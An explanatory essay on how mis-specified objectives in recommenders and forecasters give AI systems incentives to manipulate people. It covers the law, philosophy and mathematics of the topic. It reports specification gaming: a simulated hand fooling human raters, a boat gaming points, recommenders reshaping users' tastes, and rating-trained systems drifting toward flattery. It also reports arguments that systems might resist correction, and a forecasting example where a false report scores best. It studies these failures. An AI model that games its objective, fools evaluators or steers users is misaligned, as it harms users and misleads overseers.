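# How mis-specified objectives in predictive systems could lead to manipulation of people

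## What is a mis-specified objective, and when does influence become manipulation?

A mis-specified objective is a target that an AI system can hit in ways its designers did not want. If the target depends on what people click, choose or approve of, one such way is to change the people. This concern applies even to ordinary systems, such as one that picks stories for a news site.

The engineers at such a site want to know which stories each visitor will open, so they build a recommender system, software that chooses what to show each person, and train it on records of past visits. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers over many rounds to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the objective. Here the objective is prediction error, the gap between the clicks the system forecast and the clicks visitors made.

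The system can reduce its error in two ways. It can learn its readers' tastes, as the engineers intended, or the stories it picks can change the readers until their clicks are easy to predict. Suppose a reader opens half of the political stories she sees, in no discernible pattern. A perfect forecaster would put her chance of clicking at 50% every time and still have an average squared error of 0.25. If a few months on the site lead her to open nine in ten, the lowest achievable error falls to 0.09 without any improvement in forecasting.

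*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a news site's readership can shift. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. If x is the reader and the story, and y is whether the reader clicks, the site can change P(x), the mix of readers it has. For example, inflammatory coverage may please people with extreme views and drive moderates elsewhere. The site can also change P(y|x), how a given reader responds to a given story. A fake news story seems more accurate to people who have seen it before, an effect psychologists call illusory truth, and presumably it also interests them more.

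This can happen without anyone at the news site wanting it. The engineers cared about informing people, or perhaps about keeping subscribers happy, but both are hard to measure from server logs. Clicks are easy to count, so the engineers used them as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. A system that optimizes hard for a proxy can increase it without improving what it stands for.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report having collected around 60 examples. Several come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. One agent was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block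 upside down. Another agent, steering a boat in a racing game, got points for hitting green blocks along the course, and went round in circles hitting the same ones. In a third case, people judged from a camera view whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

The hand is the most relevant of these examples because the loophole was a person's judgement. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine a traffic system whose reward depends on satisfying drivers. It could earn high reward by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the objective does not distinguish between them. Better learning algorithms can make this worse, since a strong one may find an intricate loophole that a weak one misses. The block, the boat and the hand are toy cases,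 though, and the traffic system is hypothetical. These examples establish that gaming happens and that a human judge does not reliably prevent it, but not that any system has yet gamed a person's preferences.

### Where the manipulation comes from

Designers can get more than the objective wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) also lists mistakes in the training data, in the training process, and in what a system should do when it meets situations unlike those it trained on. Manipulation can arise from more than one of these kinds of mistakes.

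Manipulation involving an AI system can come from the people using it, from its training data or from the objective it maximises. When a political campaign uses a chatbot to write deceptive adverts, the manipulation comes from the campaign. Training data can be a source because engineers train language models to continue existing text, including novels and web pages full of guilt trips and sales patter, and the models can reproduce that style when a prompt calls for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the objective is the source. A recommender maximises engagement by steering viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

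Mis-specified objectives produce the kind of manipulation that a system learns because it improves the system's score. This is hard to separate fully from copying, since a language model that imitates a manipulative letter also lowers its prediction error. The difference is whether anyone's reaction affects the score. The language model gets credit for matching a letter that already exists, whether or not the letter would fool anyone, while the video recommender gets credit only if the viewer keeps watching.

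### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues arrange existing definitions of manipulation along four axes and ask how to measure each axis. They do not offer a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward, or lower its error, during training. An analyst can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through whatever those decisions affect, to its score. If a path from decision to score passes through the user's tastes, the system has an incentive to control those tastes. A recommender that adds up its reward over many rounds has such a path, because the post it shows today affects the user's state of mind tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's clicks.

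The chart is harder to draw in practice because it is unclear whether a person's beliefs and preferences belong in one box or two, and the system may not divide them either way. Even a correct chart can't establish whether a system will manipulate people. A system can have an incentive to do so and never act on it because it had too little data or its training stopped too soon. A system with random settings could also, in principle, manipulate someone by chance without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless expect training incentives to account for a good part of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and engineers can at least change those incentives.

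The concept of intent is meant to distinguish systems that act on an incentive from systems that only have one. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and they stress that designers remain responsible. They want to separate reliable patterns of behaviour from accidents. One proposal they discuss, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system performed it and had alternatives, but none of them had higher expected utility under the system's own world model and utility function. A language model has no readable world model or utility function, so nobody can check the last condition. A more promising test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether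 it adapts. If a recommender switches to flattery when outrage stops attracting clicks, that suggests outrage was a way to get clicks.

Researchers have not agreed on a test for intent, but a definition of manipulation that ignores intent would be too broad. Learning systems explore by trying actions more or less at random, so a system that used a covert and harmful trick once by chance would count as a manipulator, even if it never did so again.

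Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers could measure it by asking her, but people are often wrong about how software works, and asking whether the feed changed her mood makes her more likely to say yes. They could instead measure how well users understand the system, on the theory that understanding leaves less room for hidden influence, but nearly everyone, including engineers, would fail such a test on a large recommender. It is also unclear what she has to be unaware of. Almost every feed is covert if she only has to be unaware of how the system ranks posts, but hardly any feed is covert if she has to be unaware that a system is operating.

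Harm is the most awkward of the four to assess. The natural test is counterfactual, asking whether the reader would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action, but the answer depends on what "without" means. Comparing her with her former self would penalise a news site for informing her. Comparing her with the person she would have become anyway is better, and some of the same researchers had tried to estimate such "natural shifts" in earlier work. But the absence of a recommender could mean a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform. She might also have drifted into polarised views unaided, in which case the baseline would itself be a bad outcome.

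Intentional influence on people does not always seem to be manipulation. Some writers avoid drawing a line by treating all of it as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a tutoring system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the system would be useless if it did not change what pupils believe. Anyone measuring harm therefore has to take a view on which changes in a person are legitimate.

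### A good argument, a nudge and an addictive feed

Philosophical definitions of manipulation differ in what they emphasize. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Under this definition, persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which removes their other options, are not manipulation because both happen openly. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs.

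Robert Noggle finds no such agreement in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his survey of the field for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026). He groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each misses some cases. The target of nagging or a guilt trip usually knows what is going on, which is a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation must be covert. Susser and colleagues suspect that openly guilting someone is mostly a failed attempt to do it secretly, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is probably not trying to hide it.

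Kenton and colleagues, writing about systems that act only through language, in effect join the three families with an "or". Under their definition, which does not require intent, a system manipulates a person if her response benefits the system, as judged by its objective, and the system has either bypassed her deliberation, put her in a faulty state of mind, or made her face a penalty for not complying.

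Good arguments are the easiest case for these definitions. If a chatbot gives sound reasons for a vaccination and the user changes his mind, none of the definitions counts this as manipulation, even if the chatbot's score goes up. Krueger and colleagues similarly want to remove a system's incentive to change preferences without preventing the changes that good evidence brings about. But true statements can still be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can do it by telling you about real, recent crashes.

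People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues say nutrition labels are not, because they help shoppers think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement works outside awareness and relies on a bias, but they add that it may still be justified. The cafeteria does not seem manipulative on the trickery and pressure accounts, since the customer acquires no false belief and faces no penalty for reaching to another shelf. For Kenton and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether a system scored on salads sold had arranged the shelves, and whether shelf height really bypasses deliberation.

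Defenders of nudging reply that some influence is unavoidable, since some food has to go at eye level. A recommender's operator could say the same, since something has to come first in the feed. But this does not justify choosing an influence for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

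A feed might keep a man scrolling past midnight when he had meant to stop at eleven. He knows the app is designed to hold his attention, but he does not know which of his weaknesses the ranking exploits and could not easily find out. The feed is therefore probably covert and exploitative enough to count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. The trickery account fits badly, because he has no obvious false belief. Noggle's own recent theory fits better. It holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's own better judgement, which is almost exactly what the man does. The test in Kenton and colleagues would also count the feed as manipulation if it were extended from language to rankings, so long as the scrolling bypasses deliberation. But they concede that their definition is broad enough to include a story that plays on the emotions, and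 a gripping novel also keeps people up. It is difficult to distinguish the novel from the feed without returning to harm, or to what the man would endorse on reflection.

Researchers also disagree about the harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of online manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Klenk and Hancock reply, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to demonstrate a loss of autonomy empirically. Even after showing that a feed exploits a bias, they still have to show how it has affected the people who use it.

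### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Read strictly, the word "intentionally" in the definition from Susser and colleagues would exclude manipulation that an algorithm learns. This is a small problem for them, because they have in mind firms and campaigns that target people on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the harder case of an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps whichever increase engagement. The algorithm may well end up with a set of influences that no person chose, but that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

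One could argue that the algorithm does not manipulate because manipulation requires intent, or deny that manipulation requires a state of mind. Noggle expects many readers to dislike both positions. Others say that technology manipulates in a looser sense or exerts "manipulation-like" influence, but this is mostly a decision about words. The more interesting replies require a weaker form of intent. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether the method gives the target any reasons. An algorithm that keeps whatever works closely fits Klenk's description, because it does not check whether a notification succeeded by informing people or by frightening them. A related view attributes the carelessness to the designers, who could have built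 in such a check but did not.

These negligence accounts suit learned manipulation best, since they explain how there can be fault even when nobody planned to manipulate. The behavioural test of intent is more useful for finding out whether a particular system manipulates people, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's state of mind.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems when four conditions are all met. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant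 harm, or be reasonably likely to. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording is unclear about whether anyone must intend the manipulation, since "purposefully" suggests so but "or the effect" suggests otherwise. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, extend "purposefully manipulative" to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, this can happen when the training data contain many manipulative techniques, or when the system games reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a system's outputs and training pushes it towards higher ratings. For the first case, the Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues. Under the guidelines, the "objective"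 need not be a human's either, because the system may pursue an implicit one of its own.

The European Commission illustrates "effect" with a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban can apply even though the provider meant well. The ban depends on whether the system can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and whether the provider took appropriate steps to prevent it.

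Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. The guidelines give no way to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem with their exploring system, and the sensible reading is probably the same in both cases, that behaviour is not incidental if training has reinforced it because it reliably raises the score. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could disagree.

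Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, distorting a person's behaviour can be either the system's "objective" or its "effect". A regulation of July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5 on other subjects, namely sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both were due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

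For feeds and recommenders, the deciding condition is significant harm. The European Commission treats a game that hooks children with unpredictable, personalised rewards as a likely breach of Article 5(1)(b), and it accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. But it also says the prohibitions should be read narrowly, and that they don't cover companies that pursue engagement while respecting users' autonomy and doing them no significant harm. The news site from the beginning would probably not be in breach. Its readers' tastes might have narrowed without their ever learning why, but they would struggle to show that this had done them significant harm.

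## Why would a flawed objective give a system a reason to influence people?

The argument that a news site's recommender could learn to change its readers, without anyone asking for that, has five premises:

1. The system's score depends on what people do or say.
2. The system's outputs affect people.
3. People in some states of mind produce higher scores than people in others, and the outputs can move them there.
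4. The objective puts no cost on changing people.
5. Training favours whatever raises the score.

If the first four premises are true, a system can do better on its objective by changing people. If the fifth is also true, we can predict that the system will learn to do so. A system trained on clicks, watch time or ratings satisfies the first premise by design. Few people would deny that feeds affect their readers to some extent, but the size of the effect matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that can barely influence people will gain little by doing so. Most critics dispute the last two premises, or a more general thesis about AI that people often use to support the argument.

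### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

When an objective leaves out something people value, a system pursuing that objective can end up reducing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several goods and a machine whose objective counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so producing more of the counted goods eventually means less of the others.

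Their example is a recommender. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100, which represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the site starts with low revenue and a contented community:

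| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation at first raises both the proxy and the total, so anyone who stopped at the midpoint would consider the project a success. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and subtracts 1.86 from the total.

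Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising a proxy settles anywhere, it settles with every good the proxy omits at its minimum. For example, suppose a system scored on revenue stops while well-being is still above its minimum. It could score higher by giving up a little more well-being and spending the freed attention on revenue, so it has not finished optimising. The proof assumes that the proxy rises with every good it counts and that every good uses up some of the budget, which in this example is attention. The minimum might still be tolerable.

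A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the designer's losses can exceed any limit. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.) This holds, for example, when value and cost are sums over the goods, each extra unit of a good is worth less relative to its cost, and the cost of an extra unit never shrinks towards zero. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted good can fall low enough. The recommender example doesn't meet this condition. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the damage stops at 14.14.

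The theorems show why it matters that an objective doesn't penalize changing people. But they describe neglect rather than manipulation. Well-being falls because it competes with revenue for attention, and nothing in the model alters a reader to get her clicks. Applying the result to manipulation requires adding readers' independence of judgement to the omitted goods and showing that getting more clicks means reducing it. If the stories that informed people best were also the ones they clicked most, there would be no trade-off.

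### Means that serve many goals

The idea that a system might change people as a means to something else comes from a different literature. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, such as a drive to improve themselves. Nick Bostrom developed this idea into what is now called the instrumental convergence thesis, in a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Things such as survival, resources and better technology would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them whatever their final goals are.

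If people can raise or lower a system's score, the system benefits if they are inclined to raise it. Influence over people could therefore belong on Bostrom's list, although he does not include it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied this reasoning to existing software in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than just showing them what they like, because it can then feed them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

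Russell gives a specific version of the third premise and writes as though it describes what social media already does. Showing that it does would take evidence from real platforms. The theory also has a gap, because a reader who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but earns the site nothing. Predictability brings in clicks only when the reader is reliably interested in something the site can supply. That may be true of political extremists, but it may also be true of people with other strong interests, such as gardening.

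### How to draw the recommender's incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact rules for causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects.

For the recommender, the analyst starts with a decision node for the posts it shows and a utility node for clicks. Three structure nodes represent the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after the posts have influenced them. An arrow runs from the original opinions to the model, and another from the model to the posts, because the model is the information available when the system chooses. An arrow also runs directly from the posts to clicks, since people click on what they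 see. The posts and the original opinions each have an arrow to the influenced opinions, which have an arrow to clicks.

A system can have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on a node if a path in the diagram runs from the decision through that node to the utility. The influenced opinions are on such a path, because posts affect them and they affect clicks. The original opinions are not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though the site might well earn more if it could choose them. The user's sleep would not be on such a path either if tiredness made no difference to her clicks. A feed might still ruin her sleep, but only as a side effect.

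The definition behind the test compares the expected score under the best available policy with the expected score if the posts stayed the same but the user had the opinions that a different choice of posts would have produced. The incentive exists if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy, given what the system observes, where U is the score, X is the user's opinions, and X_d is what those opinions would have been under some other choice d. Suppose the best policy is to show political posts, and a user stirred up by them clicks on 70% of them. If she would have clicked on only 50% of the same political posts after a period of seeing cookery posts, the other 20 percentage points come from the change in her opinions.

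In a causal diagram, a path from the system's choices through the user's opinions to the system's score shows that an incentive to change those opinions is possible, because some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create one. The diagram looks the same whether changing the opinions would add 20 points to the score or a hundredth of a point. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that the analyst has to know the causal structure already. Without a path there is no incentive, so the test is better at ruling out an incentive than at confirming one. They use the test to suggest a different objective, which scores the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. In principle this removes the path through the influenced opinions, because the score no longer depends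 on what the changed user does.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, apply the same test to systems that learn from human ratings. A rater reads an answer before scoring it, so the answer can influence the rater and, through the rater, the score. This path exists even in a single exchange, though they expect the effect to be stronger in longer ones. They say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the graphical conditions for intending an outcome are the same as those for having an incentive to control it, so a diagram does not show which is present.

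### Do the critics of instrumental convergence refute the argument?

Philosophers have criticised the instrumental convergence thesis on several grounds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what it would be rational for a superintelligent agent, Sia, to do if her desires were chosen at random. In a one-off choice between any two options, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. In more complicated decisions, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's current desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

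Gallow also thinks the phrase "will be incentivised" hides a bad inference, because it can mean either that something would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

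Other critics object to different parts of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts are inadequate for this purpose. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Others partly defend the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he shows that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing its ultimate goals, which limits what the thesis can predict. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as a claim that capable, goal-directed systems may show instrumentally convergent behaviour under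 some conditions, and tests language models for signs of it.

Most of this does not affect the argument about recommenders. The thesis is about what to expect from an agent whose goals we don't know, but we know the recommender's objective because engineers chose it. Sharadin's question about promotion is easy to answer here, because promoting the objective means increasing a number. The argument also doesn't require the recommender to preserve its goals, seek power or be superintelligent. A system that maximises clicks gets its whole score from what people do, whereas Sia can fetch milk without changing anyone's opinions.

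The argument that a flawed objective can give a system a reason to influence people does not depend on the general thesis. It also lends that thesis little support, since a feed that shapes its readers' tastes may have no tendency to resist being switched off.

Two of the objections do carry over. One is Gallow's point about what is lost by pursuing something useful. Suppose a reader clicks on six in ten recipes. She clicks on only three in ten political posts at first, but after she has seen 20 of them, her tastes change and she clicks on eight in ten. The site loses six clicks over those first 20 posts and then gains two for every ten posts, so it takes another 30 posts to break even. A system that counts only the next click should keep showing her recipes, but one that counts clicks over the next 100 posts should show her political posts, since it would get 70 clicks instead of 60. This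 is why Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, associate the incentive to change tastes with training over long horizons. Other researchers use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user in this way to get more engagement later.

Thorstad objects to the premise that the objective doesn't penalise changing people. He accepts that an objective could be badly wrong if engineers had to hard-code it as a simple instruction such as maximising watch time. A watch-time recommender has no moral scruples like the ones that stop him from robbing banks. But he doubts that more advanced systems would need such crude instructions, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and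 asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad tested how a model answers when someone describes a monstrous plan to it. The model's refusal is a decent reply to Russell's cautionary story about tumours, but it is less reassuring about manipulation. A system that learns from approval could drift towards flattery in small steps, none of them monstrous, because each step earned it slightly better ratings. Raters also like a well-phrased refusal, so we can infer little from the refusal about what else the model has learned from the ratings.

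### An incentive can exist without affecting behaviour

Training does not always favour whatever raises the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

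If a site's moderate readers are harder to predict than its extreme ones, its recommender has an incentive to drive the moderates away, because its forecasts would then be more accurate. But if the learning algorithm doesn't account for how today's stories affect who visits tomorrow, the incentive stays hidden. Engineers might then add a second layer of training that runs several recommenders side by side, discards the worst and copies the best. A recommender that has driven away its moderates will score better, so this layer can reveal the incentive even though the objective hasn't changed. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because working out which stories drive people away could be too hard, or because the system might gain more by getting better at predicting the readers it already has.

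If a recommender doesn't influence its readers, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may just need more training, and it is hard to tell which by watching it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built very simple test environments to distinguish the two cases. A more defensible premise is that training favours behaviour that raises the score, provided the system happens to try that behaviour and the training procedure gives it credit. Both conditions have to be checked for each system.

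### Does Goodhart's law make the argument stronger?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) combine this law with instrumental convergence in an argument about general-purpose AI. They argue that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, that the objective never fully captures what the developers want, and that under strong optimisation these gaps can make the system's behaviour actively harmful. Instrumental convergence then leads the system to resist correction, and people lose control of it. They conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimise.

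The first step is true but establishes less than it seems to. Maier and colleagues show that some error always remains, but not that it is large. Some of the error even helps, because a system that optimises its objective poorly will also be poor at exploiting the objective's flaws.

The step about strong optimisation relies on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which cover specific families of probability distributions. Let M be the measured score, G what the developers really want, and ξ = M − G the gap between them. A system can have a very high M because G is high or because the gap is large. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme gaps, optimising M remains useful. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody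 can write down G. They still call the harmful case a "plausible default" because human preferences are complicated and the gap can grow in many directions. This reasoning supports caution but doesn't show how common extreme gaps are.

The last step is the weakest because it depends on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad and others dispute. The paper mentions their objections but doesn't answer them, and it presents its conclusion as conditional on instrumental convergence. A reader persuaded by Gallow or Thorstad can therefore accept all of the paper's claims about Goodhart's law and still reject its conclusion about loss of control.

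Maier and colleagues note that a model can change the environment it learns from, and their standard example is a recommender whose suggestions alter what users do. They set this effect aside "for simplicity" because they consider the research too preliminary, but it is the most important part of the paper for explaining manipulation, since it connects a bad proxy to influence over people. If a recommender can change its users, it can widen the gap between what they click on and what is good for them, even without a drive for power.

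## Does rewarding accurate forecasts reward making people predictable?

A system rewarded only for accurate forecasts can still gain by making people easier to predict, because many forecasts affect what they predict. Accuracy looks like a much safer objective than clicks, since the system isn't rewarded for selling anything or pleasing anyone. Partly for this reason, some AI safety researchers have proposed building "oracles", powerful systems that only make predictions.

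### Why honesty pays when forecasts change nothing

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and reports probability r. A common penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r equals q. The second is the uncertainty of the event. If the report does not affect the event, the forecaster cannot change the second term, so the best policy is to make the first term zero by reporting q.

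Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report always does at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if it always does better. Squared error and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed, this is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The case for honesty assumes that the probability q stays the same when the report r changes.

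### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions like this performative because they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers, D(θ) for the mix of cases the bank meets once it is using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. The model's average error on the cases it brings about is its performative risk:

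PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases it now faces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The formulas differ only in where the cases come from. The bank would have to compare how each candidate model performs in the world that candidate would create to find the optimal one. To check whether its current model is stable, it only has to retrain on cases from the present world and see whether it gets the same model.

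The optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, which is why much of the technical literature treats it as the goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the optimal model as typically more desirable but harder to find and verify. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that reduce performative risk directly.

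Whether the optimum is desirable depends on how the model reaches it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two mechanisms in performative prediction, learning and steering, and connects steering with the power of digital platforms. A lender could lower its performative risk by understanding its customers better or by pushing them into situations where their behaviour is easy to predict.

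### Extreme probabilities earn better scores

An honest forecaster's expected error still includes the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), which is zero when the event is certain. That term shrank when the news site's reader went from opening half of the political stories to opening nine in ten, so the site's lowest achievable error fell from 0.25 to 0.09. If a forecaster could announce either 50% or 90%, and the event's true probability would then match the announcement, both forecasts would be honest but the second would score much better.

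Every strictly proper scoring rule creates the same incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs about the event once the forecast is published. They prove that a fixed point between other fixed points never has the best expected score. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers consult it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They assume readers respond in a way that produces fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at the other two, so among honest forecasts, the forecaster scores equally well whether a run is unlikely or likely, and worse when the outcome is less certain.

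*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the extreme case, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". More predictable people do allow a forecaster to score higher, but a forecaster can choose between fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate once reported, only if its reports have a great deal of influence. For two different forecasts both to be fixed points, a one-point change in the reported probability must, somewhere between them, change the event's actual probability by at least one point. A newspaper might have that much influence over nervous depositors, but few forecasts of ordinary behaviour do.

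### The best report can be false

A forecaster with less influence may have only one honest forecast and still do better by giving a different one. Suppose a website publishes the probability r that a concert will sell out, and fans hurry to buy tickets if they expect it to. The true probability of a sell-out is 0.3 + 0.5r. The only honest forecast is 0.6, the solution to r = 0.3 + 0.5r, and its expected squared error is 0.24.

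Putting 0.3 + 0.5r in place of q in the expected penalty makes the r² terms cancel and leaves 0.3 − 0.1r. The error therefore keeps falling as the report rises, all the way to 1:

| Report | True probability | Cost of misreporting | Uncertainty of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
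| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

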